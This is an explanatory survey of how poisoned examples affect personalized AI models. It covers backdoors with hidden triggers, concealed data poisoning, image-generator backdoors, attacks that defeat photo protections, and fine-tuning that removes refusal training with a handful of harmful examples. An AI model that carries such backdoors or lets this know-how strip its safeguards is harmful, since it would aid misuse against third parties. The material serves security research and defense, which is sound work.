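# Poisoned examples in few-example personalization of AI models

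## How a few examples change a model and who can tamper with them

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on a vast body of text. Further training makes the model helpful and polite, and refusal training makes it decline harmful requests. The resulting model has a fairly generic style. Personalization adapts it to one person, group or task with examples, preferences or stored notes, often using only a little material, such as a few old emails or a dozen corrected answers. The provider is the company that runs the model and offers to personalize it.

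Anyone who can influence such a small set of examples has a chance to influence the model. A poisoned example is a training example that someone has chosen or altered to cause behavior that the provider or the model's user doesn't want. How widely and for how long it affects the model depends on the personalization method. Some methods add something while the model is running, while others alter the weights.

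### Methods that leave the weights alone

The simplest method is to put demonstrations in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. A demonstration is an example request paired with the answer the model should give. The model itself does not change, so the demonstrations influence its predictions only while they are in the prompt.

The results of few-example personalization vary a lot. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, compared seven ways to fit a model's language to one person's tolerance for insults, threats and similar content without training the model. A prompt with a safety instruction and a few matching examples did best, closing 47 percent of the gap in toxicity scores between the model's answers and the answers the person had preferred. The other six methods closed 28 to 35 percent. But the same prompt ranked among the worst at personalizing,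 since part of its gain came from milder text for everybody. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, had less success with prompting. For each of 203 researchers, they showed a model three of the researcher's abstracts and asked for a new one in the same style. A program that attributes texts to authors identified the right researcher for 28.1 percent of the new abstracts. It identified the right researcher for 31.0 percent when the prompt had no examples, presumably from the subject matter.

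Stored memories also reach the model through the prompt. In the simplest arrangement described in *PersistBench* (2026), the memory is a set of short statements about the user, and the system adds the whole set to the user's question at the start of each session. The model's weights don't change, but each statement reappears in every session until someone removes or rewrites it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, whereas details it draws from past chats can change over time. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 percent of them without the user asking.

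Activation vectors act further in. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as input. An operator can add a fixed list of numbers, the vector, at chosen layers:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a + \lambda v$$

Here $a$ stands for the ordinary activations, $v$ for the vector and $\lambda$ for its strength. To get $v$ for an author, Popp and colleagues recorded the average activations on that author's abstracts and subtracted the average on the model's own neutral abstracts of the same papers. The difference was roughly the author's style without the topics. Adding it at three middle layers raised correct attributions to 34.5 percent. Adding it at all 36 layers wrecked the output, and correct attributions fell to 2.5 percent in a separate check. The change lasts as long as the operator keeps adding the vector, which can be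 stored and reused in every session.

### Methods that change the weights

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning the training material consists of demonstrations. The software feeds the model a request, then goes through the wanted answer token by token and checks how probable the model rated each token that actually comes next. A penalty, the loss, grows as that probability shrinks. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, used this form of it to train models on one scientist's prose:

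$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_{\theta,\phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$D$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ is a request, and $y$ is the desired answer, which has $|y|$ tokens. $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. $\theta$ stands for the weights that stay fixed and $\phi$ for the parameters that training can change. A token to which the model gave a probability of 90 percent adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 1 percent adds 4.6. Training also pushes a token's score up with a strength proportional to one minus its probability, so an answer the model would rarely have written changes it more, at first, than an answer much like its own. The new weights last until someone replaces or retrains them.

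Changing all the weights for each user would mean storing a complete model for each user. An adapter avoids this. It is a small set of added weights, often trained by the LoRA method, that customizes a model while the original weights stay fixed. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices, and LoRA adds to a matrix $W$ the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is their narrow dimension, and $\alpha$ scales the update. A square matrix with 2,560 rows and columns holds about 6.6 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it needs only 40,960, or about 0.6 percent as many. The adapter affects every query while the provider has it loaded, and unloading it restores the original model exactly. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) notes that OPPU, a method that fits one adapter per person, uses the same adapter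 for all of that person's queries. A flawed training example among the business letters can therefore affect an answer about cooking.

Preference tuning trains on judgments that one answer is better than another, or on thumbs up and down. In a common version, direct preference optimization, the software keeps an unchanged copy of the model for reference. Given a request $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it lowers this loss:

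$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

$\pi$ gives an answer's probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability under the copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly departures from the copy count. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the copy. Supervised fine-tuning makes wanted answers more likely. Preference tuning also makes unwanted answers less likely relative to wanted ones, so swapping the labels in a pair trains the model to favor the unwanted answer. The changes are stored in the model's weights or in an adapter and last as long as those are kept.

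A bad example is much easier to undo when it is saved as a note than when the model has been trained on it. A user can simply delete a note from a list of memories. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that updating information in a model's weights is difficult and often requires retraining. To undo a bad example in a fine-tuned model, the provider has to work out which example it was, go back to an earlier version, and train again without it.

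### Twenty letters, fifteen updates

Suppose a person wants a model to draft letters in her style and supplies 20 of her old ones, each paired with a short request that the letter answers. Twenty is a realistic number. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, written for a service that the company is now closing, sets the minimum at 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

The number of epochs and the batch size determine how many times the weights change. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* defines an epoch as one complete pass through the training set and the batch size as the number of examples the model processes before each update. With batches of 4, one pass through 20 letters takes 5 updates, and three passes take 15.

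Each update runs the same way. The software computes the loss on the four letters in the batch. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every adjustable weight the direction and the rate at which a small change would raise the loss. It averages the gradients of the four letters and moves all the adjustable weights a small step the opposite way:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\nabla L_i(\phi)$$

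Here $L_i$ is the loss on letter $i$, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Most training software uses a refinement of this rule that works on the same principle. The next batch starts from the new weights. By the end, each letter has been used in 3 of the 15 updates and has counted for a quarter of the average each time.

The letters share some habits. Perhaps she never uses exclamation marks and always signs off with "Yours". Batch after batch pushes the model toward these habits, and the pushes add up. Only one letter pushes the model toward a date or street name that appears nowhere else, though several passes through the letters can be enough for it to memorize such details too.

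Now suppose that one of the 20 letters isn't hers. A stranger slipped it in, and it praises a particular bank. Like each of the others, it makes up 5 percent of the data and contributes to 3 of the 15 updates. If she had supplied 2,000 letters, the same settings would have produced 1,500 updates, and the stranger's letter would still have contributed to 3 of them. The other 1,497 wouldn't necessarily cancel its effect, because letters to a landlord or an aunt contain nothing that contradicts the praise of a bank.

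### Why each example has to count for much

People can provide little data for personalizing a model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the main limits on personalization by training, along with overfitting, where a model fits the particular examples and not the pattern behind them. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 still sounded like GPT-4 even with seven samples of an author's writing in its prompt. They suspect that its earlier training had set its style too firmly for a prompt to change.

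DITTO was designed to get more out of each example. It first fine-tunes a model briefly on a handful of demonstrations. It then has the model write its own answers to the same requests, treats each demonstration as better than the generated answers, and runs preference tuning on the resulting pairs. Seven demonstrations with ten generated answers apiece give 70 comparisons per round, and each round uses fresh answers. In a test with 16 people who each supplied four sample emails, DITTO's drafts won 68.8 percent of blind comparisons with drafts from other methods. Plain supervised fine-tuning won 55.5 percent, and GPT-4 with the same emails in its prompt won 51.6 percent. On a separate set of authors, most of the gain from adding demonstrations came early: going from one to three improved the win rate by 11.9 percent, and going from one to seven improved it by 15.4 percent.

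Other researchers are trying to personalize models with even less data. Popp and colleagues trained a second network that generates an adapter directly from three abstracts, with no training on the new author. For 328 researchers absent from the training data, correct attributions rose from 22.9 to 31.4 percent. Popp and colleagues concede that some of this increase could reflect a general shift toward human-sounding prose. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) reports that its method did particularly well with a single sample per user.

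All of this makes personalization easy, but it also makes a bad example powerful. The formulas above don't account for who wrote an answer or whether anyone wanted it. The loss falls when the model assigns the answer a higher probability, whatever the answer is. If a method draws ten comparisons from each demonstration, it does the same with a bad one and treats it as the preferred answer in all ten. A provider could reduce each example's effect by taking smaller steps or fewer passes, but the model would then also learn less from the customer's real letters.

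Small datasets don't teach everything equally well, though. Chakravorty trained adapters on 1,242 pairs of paragraphs, each with a machine paraphrase as the request and the scientist's original as the answer. The adapters made machine prose sound more natural but hardly moved it toward that scientist's style. A classifier put the probability that the scientist had written the results at 0.51 to 0.53, close to chance. A few examples may work in some cases because the model already has the ability and the examples only have to bring it out, which is the hypothesis behind *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*. If so, a few examples could also undo refusal training, which teaches a model to withhold abilities it has. That would fit with a 2023 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's refusal training with ten harmful examples.

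### Customers, outsiders and accidents

Harmful training data can arrive in three ways, and they leave the provider in quite different positions.

| | Who chooses the data | Who bears the harm | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer attack | The person who orders the fine-tuning | Third parties, if the altered model helps someone hurt them; the provider's reputation | The whole training file and the finished model, from a customer with a reason to disguise both |
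| Planted-data attack | An outsider who gets poisoned examples into data that another party trains on | The party that trains on the data, and the people who use its model | A file from an honest customer, mostly ordinary, with little sign of where each example came from |
| Accident | The customer, in good faith | The customer and the people who use the customer's model | A file with nothing wrong in it; trouble shows only in tests of the finished model, if the tests look for it |

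A customer can attack a model without breaking into the provider's systems. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach, and one type can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and look at the output. The provider is well placed to stop such an attack because it receives every example and can test the resulting model before releasing it. OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories of harm and blocks any model that fails too many tests in any category.

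In a planted-data attack, the attacker supplies the data and the victim trains on it with their own procedure (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*). Li and colleagues consider this the most common assumption in the research. Attackers can plant data because organizations collect examples from crowdworkers and volunteers and seldom have the means to vet them all. Sometimes the victim is the provider, as when it trains on feedback from the public. The attacker usually has less control than a malicious customer, who picks the entire file, but has the advantage that the customer being attacked wants the model to work and has no reason to suspect the data.

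Training data can harm a model even when no one has tampered with it. OpenAI warns customers that if 60 percent of the answers in a training file are refusals, but only 5 percent of real requests call for one, the finished model will probably refuse far too often. Each example may be correct, but the proportions are wrong. Li and colleagues found the opposite problem in their own tests, where fine-tuning on purely harmless samples weakened the safety behavior of models that had been trained to follow instructions.

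An attacker can choose innocent-looking examples for their effect on the model, so a provider that finds nothing objectionable in the file still can't tell an accident from an attack.

### Backdoors, triggers and success rates

Some poisoned data changes a model's general behavior, so that it complies with harmful requests it used to refuse or declines harmless ones. Other poisoned data creates a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In early attacks the trigger was typically a rare word or a string of letters. Researchers have since used sentence structures, writing styles, topics and the choice of language, and Li and colleagues suggest thinking of a trigger as a kind of condition rather than a fixed piece of text. If the stranger's letter in the earlier example taught the model to praise the bank only in letters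 about mortgages, the topic of mortgages would be the trigger. The owner could read a hundred drafts on other subjects and find nothing odd. Ordinary quality tests also miss a backdoor unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behavior the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average, here in slightly simpler notation:

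$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(y_i, M(x_i)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of test prompts, $M(x_i)$ is the model's answer to prompt $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the correct answer, if there is one. $F$ is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, and a value in between for a partial success. For a backdoor, the test prompts contain the trigger.

The results depend on $F$, which each research team defines for itself. When the target is a fixed label, such as "positive" for a film review, anyone can check the result. When the target is harmful help or a slanted opinion, researchers need a judge, which may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another AI model. For example, if a model answers 100 harmful test requests, a judge that counts every answer without a refusal might find 70 successes, while a judge that requires usable help might find 40 in the same answers.

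AI judges have biases of their own. Popp and colleagues had one choose between abstracts written by scientists and abstracts written by an unpersonalized model for the same papers, and it chose the model's version 97.9 percent of the time. They attribute this partly to a known bias toward machine-written prose and advise interpreting only the differences between methods. The same judge was 99.3 percent accurate at telling whether an abstract and an introduction belonged to the same paper, so reliability on one question doesn't guarantee reliability on another. Chakravorty had five AI models rate how machine-written some paragraphs seemed, and the ratings varied substantially between models. Agreement may be higher or lower when models judge harm instead of style.

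The starting point also matters. In Popp and colleagues' experiment, a model with no information about the author already scored 31.0 percent, and genuine abstracts scored only 53.2 percent, so a result of 36 percent is less weak than it looks. Attack success rates need a baseline too, because an untouched model complies with some harmful requests. A rate of 30 percent after an attack means little without the rate before it.

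The choice of model also matters. Li and colleagues reran attacks from different papers under one protocol because the published figures were hard to compare. One of those attacks plants a backdoor through examples in one language and triggers it in another. Earlier work had reported near-perfect success on larger models, but the attack failed entirely on the models of 1 to 4 billion weights that Li and colleagues tried.

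## Planted examples in text datasets and personal image models, 2020 to 2023

Before the public could fine-tune chat models, research on poisoned text dealt largely with attacks that planted data in large, often unchecked datasets. Attackers had already crudely exploited the lack of checking by feeding bad data to Gmail's spam filter and to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot.

### Poisoned examples that never mention their target

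Suppose a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an attacker wants it to treat every mention of a certain film as praise. The attacker could plant hostile reviews of the film in the training data with the label "positive", so that the model learns to give the title more weight than the rest of the review. But anyone who notices the odd results can search the training data for the title and delete those examples.

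Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, got around this by building poisoned examples that didn't contain the trigger phrase at all. They framed the search for such examples as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{D_p} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(D_c \cup D_p;\, \theta)$$

$D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ the poisoned examples. The right-hand side is the victim's ordinary training, which produces the weights $\theta^*$. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the resulting model makes the errors the attacker wants. Solving this exactly would mean training a complete model for every candidate set, so Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of a single training step instead. Their program started from examples with the trigger phrase and replaced words until none of the phrase remained.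 They then tested the resulting examples on freshly trained models whose weights the program had never used.

| Task and model | Clean training examples | With the trigger phrase in the poisoned examples | With the phrase concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews, RoBERTa Base | 67,439 | 50 examples: 100% of negative test sentences judged positive | 50 examples: 49% |
| Continuing a conversation, a language model fine-tuned on Reddit comments | About 50,000 | Little effect below 50 examples | 150 examples: nearly 20% of outputs about a phone were negative |
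| Translating German into English, a model trained from scratch | 160,239 | More than 30 examples: "iced coffee" became "hot coffee" every time | 150 examples: over 40% |

Wallace and colleagues considered translation much harder to poison than the other two tasks, and for translation they let the concealed examples keep the word "coffee". Controlling the text a model generates also proved harder than changing the label it assigns. In the review task, accuracy on sentences the attack did not target fell only from 94.8 to 94.7 percent.

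Cleaning the data was hard too. Many concealed examples read like broken English, but so did some genuine reviews. Wallace and colleagues ranked the full sentences by how improbable they were under a language model. A person working down that list would have had to read 622 sentences, about 9 percent of the total, to catch 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. Comparing the model's internal representations worked better and found 42 of the 50 within 1,555 sentences, but only a defender who already knew the trigger phrase could use that method. A plot of the same representations showed many poisoned examples far from the sentences they affected, so resemblance alone can't explain why the attack works.

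### A phrase poisoned across many tasks

Each of those models did one job, but by 2023 developers were training single models on hundreds of tasks written as instructions. Anyone could contribute to some of the datasets they used. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2023) tested whether planting poisoned examples in a few tasks would also affect a model's behavior on other tasks.

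The experiments used Tk-Instruct, a family of open models with 770 million to 11 billion weights. The training data came from ten datasets on sentiment and toxic language, with about 500 examples from each, and five of the datasets contained poisoned examples. The models were then tested on 13 tasks they had not been trained on, using negative texts that mentioned a chosen phrase. With 100 mislabeled examples (roughly 2 percent of the data), a model with 3 billion weights classified 92.8 percent of those texts as positive or harmless. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. The attack worked even with the phrase "this talentless actor", which the model came to treat as a compliment.

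Correctly labeled examples also worked, though less reliably. Wan and colleagues selected texts that were only slightly positive and that repeated the phrase. A human checker would have no reason to reject them. One hundred of these produced a 55.6 percent success rate and 400 produced 77.6 percent, while smaller numbers had little effect.

Wan and colleagues were alarmed that larger models seemed easier to poison. With 100 mislabeled examples, the 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the smallest one. Their other main experiment showed the reverse. They trained models on 756 tasks and tried to make them fail at any task involving the phrase, from summarizing to answering questions. Scores fell by an average of 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. The effect of size probably depends on the attack, but two experiments on one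 family of models aren't enough to be sure.

That experiment also showed that where poisoned examples are placed can matter as much as how many there are. When Wan and colleagues put 756 of them into two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost when they inserted the phrase into its test texts. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, scores fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points.

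Both teams found that models learn the ordinary task sooner than the poison, which suggests stopping training early as a defense. In Wan and colleagues' test, stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the attack's success rate from 92.8 to 21.4 percent, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 percent. Discarding the 6.3 percent of the data with the highest loss removed half the poisoned examples and reduced the attack's success rate to 35.2 percent. After six passes, however, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that removing half of them meant discarding 53.2 percent of the data. A developer who doesn't know about an attack has no obvious way to decide when to filter the data or how much accuracy to give up.

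### Teaching an image generator a new word

Meanwhile, image generators had become easy to personalize with far fewer examples. Most of the relevant ones are diffusion models. In training, the software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise with the help of a caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it.

A model of this kind turns each word of a caption into a vector before doing anything else with it. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced Textual Inversion, which adds one invented word and trains only the vector for that word. The user supplies three to five pictures of, say, a favorite mug. The software pairs them with plain captions containing the invented word and looks for the vector $v_*$ that gives the best noise estimates:

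$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y))\big\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is a compressed version of a picture with noise $\epsilon$ added, $t$ indicates how much noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of that noise. The model receives the caption $y$ as an encoding, $c(y)$, which depends on $v$. Since everything else stays fixed, training can lower the error only by making the new word describe the mug. The user can then ask for the mug on a beach or in an oil painting.

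*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes the model's weights instead. Its captions join a rare string of letters to an ordinary noun, such as "dog", so that the model can use what it has already learned about dogs. This training can make every dog the model generates look like the one in the photographs. To prevent this, the original model first generates up to about 1,000 images of ordinary dogs, and the training loss includes a second term for reproducing them. Training takes around five minutes on one processor. In a user study, participants preferred DreamBooth's likenesses 68 percent of the time and Textual Inversion's 22 percent.

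### Backdoors through the same route

Neither method checks that the pictures match the noun. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) paired captions about a car or a fridge with four to six pictures of something else, such as one particular dog, and trained on those pairs. A request containing the trigger then produced the dog. With Textual Inversion, this worked 99.3 percent of the time, as measured by an image classifier. An earlier backdoor method, which needed hundreds of pairs of pictures and text, had a success rate of 69.4 percent.

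The DreamBooth version was less dependable, with success rates from 44 to 100 percent, and it did a lot of damage to the model's normal output. When asked for a fridge without the trigger, the altered models produced an image the classifier recognized as a fridge only 6 percent of the time on average, compared with 94 percent for the clean model. This happened because DreamBooth alters weights that the model also uses for everything else. Textual Inversion caused no such damage because it stores the whole change in the new word's vector, which has no effect on a prompt without that word.

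The backdoor's success depended heavily on the number of mismatched pictures. Huang and colleagues replaced some of the six mismatched pictures with ordinary ones and tried Textual Inversion again with two triggers. With two mismatched pictures, the backdoor worked 1 to 2 percent of the time, so a stranger who slipped just one into someone else's set would have achieved almost nothing. With three it worked 49 to 75 percent of the time, and with five it worked 98 to 99 percent of the time.

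Huang and colleagues, however, had in mind an attacker who trains the model and publishes it for others to download. Fendley and colleagues classify this as model poisoning rather than data poisoning. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the risk of using a stranger's personalized model than about the risk of one bad photograph.

### Photographs altered to prevent copying

DreamBooth also made it easy to produce fake pictures of real people from a few public photographs. In *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023), Le, Phung and colleagues used poisoning to protect against this. A person adds faint noise to each photograph before posting it, and anyone who later trains a model on those photographs gets a poor likeness.

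The software chooses noise that makes the model's errors as large as possible while keeping the change to each pixel below a fixed limit. Because the exact model an imitator will end up with is unknown, the software trains a stand-in. It updates the noise against the stand-in, trains the stand-in on the altered photographs, and repeats both steps.

Le and colleagues tested this on 50 people from each of two collections of faces, using four photographs per person. In the collection where the protection worked better, a face detector found no face in 63 percent of the generated pictures, up from 7 percent without protection, and a score for similarity to the real person fell from 0.63 to 0.33. In the other collection, the share with no detectable face rose only from 10 to 31 percent.

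The same experiments showed serious weaknesses. When three of the four photographs were unaltered, the detector failed on only 8 percent of the generated pictures, almost the same as with no protection. Most people have old, unaltered photographs online, and friends post others. Compressing the protected photographs as JPEG files cut the failure rate from 63 percent to between 8 and 19 percent. Le and colleagues called the weakening slight because the generated pictures still looked bad, but a person could still be recognizable in them.

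Later tests were harsher:

- Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, studied similar tools for artists, some with millions of downloads. Simple techniques such as enlarging the image with standard software were enough to defeat them.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, tried Anti-DreamBooth and three successors on photographs that an imitator had cleaned first. For the person in their main test, Anti-DreamBooth lowered the similarity score from 0.69 to 0.40, and cleaning brought it back to between 0.55 and 0.66.
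- *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports near-normal DreamBooth results after cleaning.
- Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, removed six kinds of protection with general-purpose image models, which did better than specialized tools.

*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) describes the strongest recent protection, a trained network that produces the noise for a photograph in about a second. The paper's score multiplies the share of generated pictures with a detectable face by their similarity to the real person, so lower is better. The score was 0.443 without protection, 0.311 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.061 with the new method. Light processing such as compression or blurring removed most of the effect of nearly all the older methods, but the new method still scored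 0.12 to 0.22. It also gave some protection against SDXL, a different image generator on which the older methods they tried did nothing. But when Park and colleagues regenerated the photographs with a large image model before training, the score returned to roughly the unprotected level for every method. A photographer must add the noise before posting and can't update copies that other people have saved, so an imitator can wait for better cleaning tools.

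### Early assumptions about share and spread

Researchers commonly assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. According to Fendley and colleagues, some even defined a stealthy attack as one that poisoned only a small fraction of the data. Wallace's and Wan's teams instead reported the number of poisoned examples, but they varied it without varying the dataset size, so they couldn't separate the effect of the number from that of the share.

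The other common assumption was that the harm would stay close to the planted content. The text experiments seemed to support this, since the poisoned models behaved normally whenever the trigger phrase was absent. In Wan and colleagues' work, errors spread to new tasks, but only in texts that contained the phrase. Later work undercut both assumptions. The number of poisoned examples often mattered more than their share of the training data, narrow training data could change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects, and training with a single prompt could weaken the safeguards of both language and image models.

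## Ten harmful examples undo refusal training, 2023

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting developers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of its main chat models. A developer uploaded a file of demonstrations and received a customized model. Training on a 100,000-token file for three passes cost $2.40. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* suggested using the service to match a company's brand voice or make the model always answer in German. By the following April, customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024).

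The service also made the customer attack practical on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the provider keeps private. Customers could now change those weights by choosing the training data. OpenAI said it would screen that data for unsafe material. By November, three research teams had shown that a small file of harmful demonstrations could undo most of a chat model's refusal training. They measured their success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other 2023 models, with that year's safeguards. Newer models have long since replaced those.

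### Ten examples for less than twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's freely downloadable model, on their own machines. The training files held 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. Training made five passes through each file. With ten examples, the run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the run on Llama 2 took 5 weight updates, compared with 15 in the earlier example of the 20 letters.

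For the test, the team compiled 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibited, such as malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. GPT-4 was given the policy, the request and the answer, and scored the answer from 1 (the tested model declined) to 5 (it did exactly what the user wanted). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 harmful examples | 50 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples |
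|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The models had begun to comply with harmful requests in general. They can't have memorized answers to the test requests, because none of those requests appeared in the training files.

To check GPT-4's scores, four of the researchers scored 400 answers themselves and measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when they only separated harmful answers from harmless ones, so GPT-4 was fairly good at recognizing harm and less good at grading it. Another automatic judge, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged only 10.3 percent of the answers from the GPT-3.5 Turbo model trained on 100 examples, because it looked mainly for toxic or explicit language. A simple search found no typical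 refusal phrases in 90.9 percent of the same answers, close to GPT-4's figure.

The small differences in the table are probably due to chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated fine-tuning runs on harmless data with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance choices such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, two models that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73 and 82 percent of harmful requests. Differences of that size could explain why 50 examples seemed to have slightly less effect than 10 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not a jump from 1.8 to 88.8 percent.

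Qi, Zeng and colleagues also used a trigger to hide the attack. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful demonstrations that contained the trigger and 100 refusals that didn't. The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2 percent on test requests without the trigger and 63.3 percent on the same requests with it.

In the main experiment, every example in the file was harmful. A malicious customer can build such a file, but a stranger who slips a few examples into someone else's data can't, so the experiment doesn't show what ten harmful examples would do among a thousand ordinary ones. Adding refusals to the harmful files reduced the damage without fully restoring the model's safety, and even harmless datasets weakened refusals somewhat.

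### What the altered models could still do

An attacker gains little from a model that complies with everything but has lost its skills. All three teams checked for lost skills and found only small declines. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversation and reasoning scored from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, still above the 6.86 that the largest Llama 2 chat model scored without any attack. On seven legal tasks, the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on the three with free-form answers and worse on the four with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.

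Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, attacked eight open chat models from five organizations by training them on 100 examples, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. They asked the models 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had left out of the training data. Before the attack, 0 to 25.5 percent of each model's answers broke the safety rules. Afterward, 98 to 99.5 percent did. Training the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on only 50 examples was enough to raise its rate to 93 percent. The team also ran six standard tests, covering factual knowledge, math, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense. No model's average score fell by more than one point, although some individual scores rose or fell by more.

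The attack also carried over to other languages and longer conversations. Yang and colleagues had trained Llama 2 on single-turn English questions, but the altered model broke the rules on 98.5 percent of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French, up from about 19 percent in each language before the attack. In 28 of 30 conversations that began with a harmful answer, the next answer was unsafe too.

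GPT-4 was the most capable of the models, and only selected users could fine-tune it. Working with OpenAI, Zhan, Fang and colleagues trained it on 340 harmful examples for *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023). It gave harmful help on 4 of 59 test prompts (6.8 percent) before training and on 56 (94.9 percent) afterward. A person judged the answers and counted harmful help even when it came with a warning. No score on five standard tests fell by more than 3 points, and the score on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, fell from 82.0 to 81.3 percent.

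About 30 of the examples were nearly enough, though the model then added warnings more often. Zhan and colleagues estimated that the whole attack cost under $245, most of it for preparing the data. After they reported their results, OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts, but the team's training examples still got through. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), by contrast, reports that OpenAI's filter blocked openly harmful files for GPT-4.

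### Why so little data is enough

Meta had used about 100,000 safety examples for Llama 2, and these teams reversed most of the effect with 100 or fewer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers the leading explanation. It argues that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

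$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, h_3, \ldots \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the answer. Refusal training can make the answer very unlikely by shrinking the first factor alone. The second factor, the probability of continuing once the answer has begun, can stay as high as it was before that training. An update that restores the first factor then restores the probability of the whole answer.

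Several experiments support this. When Llama-2-7B-Chat received harmful requests, 96.1 percent of its answers began with one of two stock refusal phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues then took the version of Llama 2 without refusal training and made its answers start with such phrases. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. Google's Gemma showed a similar drop. Even without refusal training, the models could continue a refusal once given its opening.

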